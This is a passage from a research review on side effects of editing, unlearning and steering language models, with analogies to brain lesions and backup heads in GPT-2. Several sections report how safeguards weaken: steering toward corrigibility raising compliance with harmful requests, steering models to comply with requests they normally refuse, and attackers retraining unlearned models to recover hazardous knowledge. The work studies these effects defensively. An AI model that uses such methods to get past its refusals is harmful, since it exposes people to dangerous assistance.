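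These results come from fine-tuning, not a localized edit. The training for each false fact used 150 questions about it, mixed with 500 others meant to preserve the model's behaviour. It adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original weights frozen. The interference formula does not apply to this kind of change, and the results may not carry over to ROME or AlphaEdit.

Errors appeared at all five distances. In one set of runs on Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of facts one step away became wrong, as did 75% of those five steps away. This slow decline could mean that errors spread from fact to fact or that training damaged the model broadly. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 50 unrelated questions to check for broad damage. But when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 100 CounterFact edits at once in a separate experiment, it got 90% of previously correct answers wrong, even though the questions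 involved none of the edited entities. Broad damage is therefore a serious alternative explanation, at least for that model.

Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts in the graph share its answer. In all four models, popular facts were more likely to become wrong after a nearby update, whether or not the updated fact was itself popular. Updating a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, although this was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. These extra errors resemble the broad deficits that follow damage to brain hubs, but popularity is a property of the graph of facts, and nobody has shown that popular facts occupy a hub inside the model.

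Part of the vulnerability may have a simpler explanation. A model that hasn't learned a fact may still be right by giving a common answer. Some popular facts it seemed to have learned could therefore have been lucky guesses, which are easy to disrupt.

Confusion between similar names explains little of why neighbouring facts become wrong after an update. Across about 139,000 pairs of updated and neighbouring facts, the similarity of the entities' names had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the neighbouring fact became wrong. When the names were nearly identical, 64% of neighbouring facts became wrong, compared with about 35% when the names were dissimilar, but fewer than 1% of pairs had nearly identical names.

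Popularity can also help in choosing which facts to protect. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a small set of popular facts far from the update. In Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the average error rate over the five distances from 80% to 68%. Protecting randomly chosen facts reduced it to 75%, and protecting rare ones to 72%.

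## What else is lost when a language model is made to forget a subject?

Unlearning has a much larger target than editing. An editor can compute the key for one subject, such as the Space Needle, but nobody can list every fact and skill that makes up a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Developers instead train on examples of the subject, and the side effects depend on how that training generalizes.

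### The two objectives

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. The loss on a token can rise without limit, so the process has no natural stopping point. It also does nothing to protect other abilities. Most methods therefore add a retain loss, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions on a second set of text.

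Under the strict standard in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a loss counts as a side effect only if a model retrained from scratch without the forget set would have avoided it. For instance, if the forget set held most of the virology in a model's training data, poor performance on virology afterwards would not count. Since retraining is rarely practical, researchers usually compare the model with the version from before unlearning.

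### How RMU works

Li and colleagues' method in *The WMDP Benchmark* is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Both of its losses apply to activations inside the model. Let *h*(*t*) be the activation at token *t* in one chosen layer, and let *h*₀(*t*) be the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. Then

forget loss = average over hazardous text of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* *u*‖²,

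retain loss = average over ordinary text of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖².

Here *u* is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and *c* sets the target vector's length. The forget loss reaches zero when every token of hazardous text produces the same vector, *c* *u*, which carries no information about the text. The retain loss is zero when ordinary text produces the same activations as before training.

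RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. In Zephyr-7B the chosen layer is layer 7, so most of the network is unchanged. The forgetting happens in the later layers, which fail on hazardous text because they receive input they can't process.

The first version of the method pushed activations in a direction computed from "expert" and "novice" prompts. Li and colleagues later found that the method worked because it made the activation vectors longer, whatever the direction, so they replaced the computed direction with a random one.

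RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text as its retain set than with the ordinary biology and computing texts collected for that purpose. Training on text close to the forget set can teach the model what it is supposed to be forgetting. But with Wikipedia text, neither the forget loss nor the retain loss directly constrains how the model handles ordinary virology, which resembles the hazardous text more than it resembles a typical Wikipedia article.

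### The cost to neighbouring subjects

The final version of the WMDP test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or is part of hazardous knowledge. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

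Li and colleagues used MMLU to measure side effects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU removed hazardous knowledge of both biology and computer security. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64 → 31 | 75 → 31 | 75 → 34 |
| Hazardous computer security | 44 → 28 | 50 → 29 | 52 → 31 |
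| Virology | 52 → 26 | 57 → 22 | 50 → 34 |
| Ordinary computer security | 65 → 45 | 84 → 46 | 80 → 58 |
| College biology | 68 → 63 | 89 → 84 | 83 → 81 |
| All of MMLU | 58 → 57 | 73 → 71 | 68 → 67 |

The damage barely shows in the overall MMLU score because the test covers 57 subjects. A 26-point loss in one subject lowers an equally weighted average by less than half a point. Virology scores fell to chance in two of the three models. In all three, scores fell more on ordinary computer security than on hazardous computer security, although the hazardous score had less room to fall.

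RMU was still a clear improvement on what came before. Three older methods lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by 7 to 17 points, and none of them got its score on hazardous biology below 43%.

The loss also depends on which subject is removed. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove international and professional law, Zephyr-7B's score on jurisprudence fell from 71% to 37%. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score by only about four points, and removing physics lowered the mathematics score by about five. Dual-use knowledge may explain part of the loss in virology, but it can't explain the loss in jurisprudence, which is not dangerous. However, jurisprudence is arguably part of law, so a developer who wanted to remove law might not consider this loss a side effect.

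The biology forget set, which consists of the research papers from which the WMDP questions came, also contains a lot of harmless text. Some of the virology loss may therefore come from a forget set that is too broad, and a better unlearning method couldn't prevent that part of the loss.

### How far the damage spreads

A linear model gives a first idea of which knowledge is most at risk. Suppose a model predicts *w*·*x* for an example *x*. Each step of gradient ascent on a forgotten example *f* adds some multiple of *f* to the weights *w*. If the total added is *s* *f*, the prediction for *f* changes by *s*(*f*·*f*), and the prediction for *x* changes by *s*(*f*·*x*). Relative to the forgotten example, the other one therefore changes by

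(*f*·*x*) / (*f*·*f*).

This is the interference formula for knowledge editing with *C* set to the identity. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* proves a corresponding result for this kind of model. The damage, measured against retraining, falls mainly on retained examples aligned with the forgotten one.

Su and colleagues measured the spread in real language models. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They then had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn each of the 100 sets separately, using three methods. The table shows the average results for gradient ascent on Llama. The quiz was a multiple-choice test the researchers generated from the passages.

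| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 5.2 | down 9.3 points |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.8 | down 3.6 points |
| Passages on the other topics | 2.4 | down 2.9 points |

Damage was smaller on text less related to the forgotten text, but it was still substantial on unrelated topics. Su and colleagues measure it as log(change elsewhere) / log(change on the forgotten text). This ratio is 0 when forgetting is perfectly selective and 1 when damage is equal everywhere. The averages in the table give a ratio of about 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for other topics.

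These figures are close to a worst case, because gradient ascent has no retain term. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did far less damage, but they also made the model forget far less. NPO treats the text to be forgotten as an answer that people have rejected, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the scores of the unwanted words lowered. Perplexity on the passages to be forgotten rose to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its old value, so the small side effects may partly reflect a weak intervention, like those of a brain stimulator at low current.

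The quiz results also suggest that perplexity overstates how much the model lost. After gradient ascent, Llama could still answer 52% of questions about the forgotten passages, compared with 61% before. The model lost nearly as much on distant topics as on the same topic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that damage fades with distance. Gradient ascent may also have harmed something that all the topics depend on, such as the ability to produce normal English.

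In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found the same decline with distance in a larger test. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and generated about 353,000 questions from the articles. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had applied eight unlearning methods, including RMU. All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while two other methods caused steep losses at every distance. The accuracy curves were almost identical when they repeated the test on three other models, so the pattern of damage seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

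Distance here means how much two articles differ according to a program that compares texts. It is a rough guide to meaning. For example, the articles closest to the one on Agent Orange, the herbicide, include one about an album of the same name and one about the colour orange.

Accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on questions about even the most closely related Wikipedia topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the concept largely intact. That can't be the full explanation for RMU, since Li and colleagues developed it to work without access to the WMDP questions. The Wikipedia questions may be less specialized. They may also make any method that uses Wikipedia text as its retain set look better than it is.

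### Forecasting the damage

If the damage depends on how close two sets of text are, a developer might be able to predict it before changing the model. Su and colleagues described each pair of forget set and test set with 80 numbers, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. They trained standard statistical models to predict the ratio of logarithms from these numbers, then tested the predictions on topics left out of training.

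The distance between the average embeddings was the best single predictor of the damage. With gradient ascent on Llama, rankings of the pairs based only on measures of that distance had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual damage, and using all 80 numbers raised this to 0.54. For UNDIAL, the extra numbers did not improve the predictions.

The paper's figures for overall accuracy are inconsistent. For UNDIAL on Llama, one analysis gives a rank correlation of at least 0.86 and another gives 0.59, apparently with the same procedure. Either would be high enough to help a developer decide which side effects to test for first. But as with the map of cognitive risk in deep brain stimulation, predicting where damage will occur doesn't explain why it occurs. Su and colleagues also didn't include RMU, which intervenes on activations and might damage different things.

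### Losses that standard tests miss

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. If a harmful text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model then graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

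After RMU, Zephyr-7B got the lowest grade on 46% of 105 such questions, while the original model never did. But its MMLU score fell by only about one point, and its score on a test of easy science questions hardly changed. Its nonsense answers included one to a question about how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine.

Incoherent answers are a natural result of RMU's forget loss, which trains the model to produce abnormal activations when it reads text about the removed subject. A harmless question that uses the same vocabulary can also trigger these activations. *RA²* (2026) describes a related failure in which an unlearned model answers ordinary questions normally but becomes unstable when a harmless prompt mentions something close to the removed subject. Multiple-choice tests can miss these failures because the model only has to choose a letter, not write a coherent paragraph.

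A retain term helps only with what it covers. Ko and colleagues tested a form of gradient ascent that penalized changes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The model's score on TruthfulQA rose slightly, but its answers to 75% of the harmless questions related to the forget set got the lowest grade.

To find failures further from the forget set, Ko and colleagues trained another language model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly. They kept only the questions that had earned the maximum reward, and RMU's model failed 99% of the 75 that remained. The result shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but the 99% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

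Repairing the losses was difficult. In a model unlearned with a different method, 38% of answers to the related questions received the lowest grade. Further training on the failed questions reduced this to zero, but the share of harmful answers rose to 10% with ordinary training and 90% with a version that pulled the model's predictions back towards the original's. Ko and colleagues also tried adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again. This kept harmful answers at zero, but over three rounds the failure rate on related questions went from 38% to 8%, then 65%, then 28%. These swings suggest that the side effects depend heavily on which examples are in the retain set.

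### Changing only what is specific to the subject

Newer methods try to protect neighbouring knowledge more systematically. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning did more damage to retain examples that were closer to the forget set, so it includes those examples more often in the retain loss. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text instead because they wanted to avoid teaching the subject back to the model, and training on closer examples runs that risk.

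Another approach is to restrict which directions the training can change, much as AlphaEdit does for single facts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a projection method that does this. On Zephyr-7B and a smaller model, it lowered both hazardous scores more than RMU did and kept MMLU scores slightly higher.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) first examined which directions unlearning usually changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 directions along which activations varied most on hazardous biology text also accounted for 36% of the variance on the retain text, harmless text from the same field. When they translated the strongest directions into vocabulary, they got broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and common words such as "the". Weaker directions responded to specialized content, such as a particular laboratory technique. Existing unlearning methods made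 a large part of their changes in the strong, shared directions.

By one measure, however, the strong directions are more specific to the hazardous subject than the weakest ones. Activations varied about four times as much along the strong directions on hazardous text as on retain text, compared with about 1.3 times along the weakest. Changing the strong directions still has large side effects because the model also uses them heavily on harmless text.

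RepSelect computes the weight change that would make the hazardous text less probable, then shrinks it along the 512 strongest directions in that change. Each direction has a singular value λ that measures its strength, and RepSelect multiplies the change along it by

λ(weakest of the 512) / λ(this direction).

If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest one, only a tenth of the change along it remains. Everything outside the 512 directions stays the same, and the method applies the result to the weights in a single step.

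This resembles the least-damage formula, which also shrinks a push along directions that would disturb protected functions. But that formula bases the shrinking on the protected functions, while RepSelect's experiments based it on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that finds the directions from the retain set and divides by the square of λ, which approximates the variance on the retain data. This variant is much closer to the formula and performed better in their follow-up tests.

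They compared RepSelect with five other methods, including RMU, on three models and five unlearning tasks. For a fair comparison, they gave every method the same limit on how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could move from the original's. Within that limit, RMU and NPO hardly reduced Llama's knowledge of hazardous biology, while RepSelect reduced the average probability of each token in the correct answers to 0.017. Models modified with RepSelect stayed within 1–2% of the originals on MMLU.

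The main result is about how well the forgetting lasts. After an attacker retrained each model on related hazardous text, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competing method's. Some of these multiples are probably so high because the competing methods had achieved almost no reduction to begin with.

RepSelect's effect on neighbouring subjects is less certain. It should help to spare them, because it avoids directions that models use heavily for harmless biology text. But its limit on disruption uses Wikipedia text, which may not protect those subjects. RMU also used Wikipedia as its retain set, and it destroyed most of the models' knowledge of virology while lowering their MMLU scores by only one or two points.

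## What else changes when a model's activations are steered?

Activation steering does not change a model's weights, so researchers can easily measure its side effects by running the same prompt with and without it and comparing the answers. They have now done this for dozens of behaviours at once.

### Making and applying a direction

To make a steering direction, researchers usually write pairs of prompts that differ in one behaviour, such as whether they bring out a short answer or a long one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used about 50 pairs for each behaviour. They recorded the activations at one layer on the last token of each prompt. In each pair, they subtracted the activations for the prompt that suppresses the behaviour from those for the prompt that expresses it. The average of these differences, scaled to length 1, is the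 direction *v*. They then changed the activations at that layer at every token:

*h*′ = *h* + α *n* *v*

Here *n* is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the steering strength. If α is 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation. A negative α suppresses the behaviour.

Other methods collect the activations differently. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares activations from a prompt alone, a prompt with its answer, and an answer alone, using either the last token or an average over all tokens.

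Averaging over many pairs cancels random differences but keeps consistent ones. If the prompts that ask for thorough answers also tend to ask for examples, the direction will include some of each. Steering can then have a side effect even if the model represents thoroughness and examples separately. This side effect is more like spread than reuse, and better prompts could prevent it.

Stronger steering changes the target more, until the text breaks down. Ong and colleagues looked for the greatest strength that did not make the text repetitive or raise its perplexity by more than 20%. The limit was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. A strength that is mild for Qwen would therefore be far too high for Gemma.

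### Side effects among 67 behaviours

The study covered these two models and Gemma-3-12B. It examined 67 behaviours, including empathy, using analogies, writing secure code and refusing borderline requests. The researchers could reliably steer 52 of them in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They measured how steering each of these behaviours affected the other 66.

For each steered behaviour, they used 96 prompts and five strengths, and generated four answers to each prompt at each strength. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the answers on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. To estimate the effect on one other behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt. Its slope is

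slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)*s* / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where *s* is an answer's score and ᾱ is the average strength. They averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range of strengths, which gives the total change in score.

Suppose researchers steer a model's initiative at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and its average scores for giving examples are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10 and the strengths span 0.04, so the total change is 0.4 points.

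Ong and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 33% to 50% of pairs of behaviours, depending on the model, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour they steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards explaining its policies clearly, for example, raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied by behaviour. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

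Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects therefore don't seem to result from just any disturbance to the model, although this check covered only six cells of the table.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the table. Steering that made answers more elaborate tended to increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together and to reduce terse answers, while steering towards terseness had the opposite effects. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects. The pattern also doesn't seem to come from overlap between the scoring instructions, because the strongest pattern in unsteered answers explained only about 9% to 10% of the variance.

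Many side effects may therefore share a source, and steering at right angles to it might avoid them. But about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when the researchers removed the pattern from the table.

All these scores depend on a language model's judgement. A second judge from another model family ranked answers similarly (correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers to check the judge, the agreement met the team's standard for only four of 15 behaviours.

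### Why similar directions don't predict side effects

Side effects between two traits aren't always symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits where steering towards each significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

Side effects are usually predicted from the cosine between two steering directions. Like any measure of similarity, the cosine is the same for A and B as for B and A, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of steering A on B and the effect of steering B on A. If one effect is positive and the other is negative, the prediction must have the wrong sign for at least one of them.

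Two behaviours can have side effects of opposite sign on each other even in the linear model, because a behaviour's steering direction can differ from its readout. Suppose two behaviours have steering directions *v*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₂ = (0, 1), and readouts *r*₁ = (1, −0.5) and *r*₂ = (0.5, 1). Each direction raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering the first behaviour changes the second by *r*₂·*v*₁ = 0.5, while steering the second changes the first by *r*₁·*v*₂ = −0.5. The cosine between the steering directions is 0, so it does not predict either effect.

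The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. They also tested a common safety check, which measures the cosine similarity between a steering direction and the model's refusal direction. This similarity had a weak negative correlation with the measured effect on refusals in all three models, and none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. A low cosine similarity is therefore not evidence that steering will leave refusals intact.

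### Following the push through later layers

To make better forecasts, Ong and colleagues modelled what later layers do to the push. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from each model. From these they learned a matrix *W* that predicts the activations four or five layers after the steered layer from those at the steered layer. For each behaviour, they also fitted a readout *r* that predicts the judge's score from the later activations. The forecast effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

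*r*ⱼ·(*Wv*ᵢ).

Swapping the two behaviours gives a different number, so this method can predict effects with opposite signs.

The method got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But plain cosine also got 66% to 75% of signs right among the effects it flagged, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cosine can do this well because in most pairs where each member affects the other, the two effects have the same sign.

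The advantage of modelling later layers is clearer when ranking all of a behaviour's side effects from most positive to most negative. The average correlation with the true ranking was between 0.27 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. A behaviour's average response to other steering directions predicted the largest effects better than either method, because some behaviours change under almost any steering. Calculating that average requires running many steering experiments first.

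### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can often get the same behaviour as steering produces by asking for it in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, measures how well each method makes a model bring up a given concept when answering unrelated questions. It also averages each method's losses on eleven other measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals.

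No activation steering method made the concept more prominent than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall. The table gives some results for Gemma-2-9B on English questions, with each column on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR, a learned steering method | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
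| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Direction from randomly split examples | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Steering is still useful when prompting isn't strong enough, since A-PSR made the concept more prominent. But difference of means, the method used in the 67-behaviour study, reduced relevance almost as much as it increased the concept's prominence.

The overall comparison depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights for each model. In more than 99.8% of the sets, no method beat prompting on both the target and the side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, this was still true in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

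The task may favour prompting, because a prompted model can mention the concept where it fits, while most steering methods change the activations at every token. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

Testing only in English can understate the side effects. When the researchers asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods made the smaller model bring up the concept about as strongly as in English. But 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, including prompting, reduced relevance more than they did in English.

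Some side effects were improvements. Weak steering with certain methods raised the smaller model's MMLU score, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The gain therefore came from the particular direction, since a general benefit of small disturbances would have survived the reversal. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 changes in untargeted behaviours and found that 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, and made up 84% of the sum of the squared changes.

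### Results for the least damaging push

Nguyen and colleagues developed COAST, an algorithm designed to find the least damaging way to steer a model. They tested it on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They steered the models to comply with requests the models would normally refuse, and measured the side effect as lost accuracy on six short tests of reasoning and knowledge. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than those steered by adding a vector. COAST slowed the models by 0.9% to 4%.

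Most of this improvement probably comes from keeping the activation's length the same. An older method, Slerp, also does this but treats changes in every direction as equally disruptive. COAST and Slerp differed by at most 0.3 percentage points in accuracy and about two points in compliance, averaged over all strengths. Slerp was slightly more accurate in two of the four models. So there is little evidence yet that weighting directions by their estimated disruption helps much.

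Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether their damage formula tracks actual losses in accuracy. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between estimated damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. However, they varied the strength of steering, and stronger steering both raises the estimate and lowers accuracy. A simpler measure of how far the activations moved might have correlated with accuracy just as well.

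### Weaker refusals

Steering towards a harmless aim can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, which is a safety aim. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests before and after steering with a difference of means. The last column shows the results when the researchers also replaced part of one layer.

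| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11% | 46% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 26% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11% | 33% | 12% |

Steering Gemma-3-4B toward corrigible answers raised its average preference for them by only three percentage points, from 77% to 80%, but as a side effect its compliance with harmful requests rose by 34 points.

The replacement is a much wider set of neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. Yu and colleagues trained it with a temporary steering vector in place, so that steering would still increase corrigibility but not change the responses to harmful requests. They then discarded that vector and made new ones by standard methods. The preference for corrigible answers was about one point lower than with ordinary steering in two models and nearly three points higher in the third.

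This suggests that corrigibility and refusal don't inherently conflict in these models. The protection also extended to sets of harmful requests not used in training. But the researchers trained each replacement for one target and one protected behaviour, so it may not prevent other side effects. A developer would therefore have to know in advance what to protect.

Testing only direct requests can also miss a loss of safety. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which steered models still refused ordinary harmful requests but became less robust to adversarial prompts, which are written to get around refusals.

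### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering, like adaptive brain stimulation, adjusts the intervention in response to current activity. One method, CAST, steers only when the activations align closely enough with a chosen direction. Another, DSAS, uses a small classifier to detect the unwanted behaviour and steers more strongly when the signal is stronger.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also selects which neurons to steer. It steers a neuron only if the neuron's activations reliably distinguish wanted from unwanted text, and only when its current activation is more typical of unwanted text. For example, if a neuron's activation averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text, with the same spread around each average, the method steers it only when its activation is above 1.

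The researchers compared the methods under a fixed limit on how much general ability the model could lose. Gemma-3-4B gave toxic continuations 6.5% of the time without steering, 3.5% with DSAS, and 0.5% with DSAS and GAPS together. At the same level of toxicity, adding GAPS also preserved more of Gemma's performance on MMLU, but it made little difference to MMLU performance in the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B.

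These tests may make conditional steering look better than it is. Fereidouni and colleagues measured lost ability with Wikipedia text and MMLU questions, which are rarely toxic, so the results depend largely on whether steering stays off when it isn't needed. They are weaker evidence of its side effects when it is on. Conditional steering is also less useful for a target such as thoroughness, which is relevant to almost every answer.

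### Steering with sparse features

Another way to reduce side effects is to look for directions that mix fewer concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. A researcher can then add one feature's direction to the activations or hold that feature at a chosen value. If each feature represented a single concept, steering it should disturb little else.

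So far, steering with these features has not reliably reduced side effects. In SteerScope's tests of Gemma-2-9B, steering with a feature chosen for the concept raised the concept score by 0.20 and lowered relevance by 0.30, a worse trade-off than steering with difference of means. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered three features that appeared related to reasoning in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%.

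*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found features that, when steered, made two models refuse more unsafe requests. But steering a random feature almost eliminated refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. In contrast, steering along random directions had almost no effect in the 67-behaviour study. One possible reason is that the autoencoder's features lie along directions the model uses, so later layers respond to them more. The experiments may also have used very different steering strengths.

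The choice of feature and method may matter a lot, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple steering methods. Sparse autoencoders can also help without supplying the steering direction. Yu and colleagues' method, SAE-Targeted Steering, learns how different steering vectors change each feature, then constructs a vector that raises one feature with fewer changes to the rest. This resembles the clean push in the linear model, with features in place of readouts, but it can only limit changes to features that the autoencoder has found.

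## Why does a function sometimes survive the removal of its parts?

Monkeys that lose either the frontal eye field, in the frontal lobe, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, have trouble moving their eyes but soon recover. If they lose both, the impairment lasts. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews experiments in which researchers permanently destroyed these structures. Each one sends signals directly to the brainstem circuits that drive quick eye movements, and apparently either can control these movements when the other is gone.

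This kind of backup makes single lesions misleading. Suppose a monkey makes 95% of its eye movements correctly with both the colliculus and the frontal eye field, 90% with either one alone, and 10% with neither. Each single lesion lowers accuracy by 5 points, so the two structures seem to account for 10 points together, but losing both lowers it by 85. The measured importance of a structure also depends on what is already missing. Destroying the colliculus lowers accuracy by 5 points in an intact monkey and by 80 in one without a frontal eye field.

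A backup pathway may not be able to take over immediately. In another experiment that Bell and Bultitude describe, researchers numbed the colliculus with lidocaine and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the two pathways were independent, the stimulation should have moved the eyes as usual. In about half of cases it produced no quick eye movement, and in the rest the eyes landed in more variable places than usual. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one structure can compensate for the other only after some reorganisation. The sudden loss of input may also have disturbed the brainstem circuits that both pathways use, much as silencing Nif briefly disturbed HVC in songbirds.

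If damaging two structures together does more harm than the sum of damaging each alone, that does not prove that they can replace each other. In an older experiment, monkeys that lost either the amygdala or the hippocampus had mild trouble recognising objects, while monkeys that lost both had a much clearer deficit. But the surgeons had also damaged the cortex next to these structures. When other researchers destroyed both structures with a toxin that spared this cortex, the monkeys had no deficit. The combined operation probably did more harm because it damaged more of the cortex, which makes this a case of spread.

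### Two routes for some words

Two routes can be interchangeable for some inputs but not others. On the dual-route account of reading, people can pronounce a word by applying rules that link letters to sounds or by recognising the whole word. Either route works for "mint". Only whole-word recognition gives the right pronunciation of "pint", and only the rules can handle an invented word such as "slint". Some patients with brain damage pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint", while others can read familiar words but not invented ones. A test of only regular words like "mint" could miss both deficits.

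*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* applies the same reasoning to a simulation of repeating a word one has just heard. The researchers cut connections within regions, between regions, or both, and expected the double lesion to reduce accuracy by more than the two single lesions added together. An example has since been measured in a language model.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John going to a store, which breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model's margin is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Three of the model's 144 attention heads, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

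The researchers then ablated all three heads, replacing each one's output with its average output on similar sentences with other names. The margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now contributed most to the right answer. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the others had copied both names or the wrong one.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this handover. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution, already 0.57 in the intact model, rose to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their usual outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. That is about half the 1.11 rise in the backups' contribution, so other parts of the model probably compensated for the rest. Removing the name movers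 and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Backups like these are hard to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues measure how much each head matters before and after removing the name movers, then rank the heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers in particular, not just to any damage.

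### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of partial recovery self-repair. It happens within a single run of the model, while the weights stay fixed, so it can't be a form of learning.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a model with seven billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. After they ablated one layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The neurons' share of the recovery depended on the depth of the ablated layer, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for nearly all of it.

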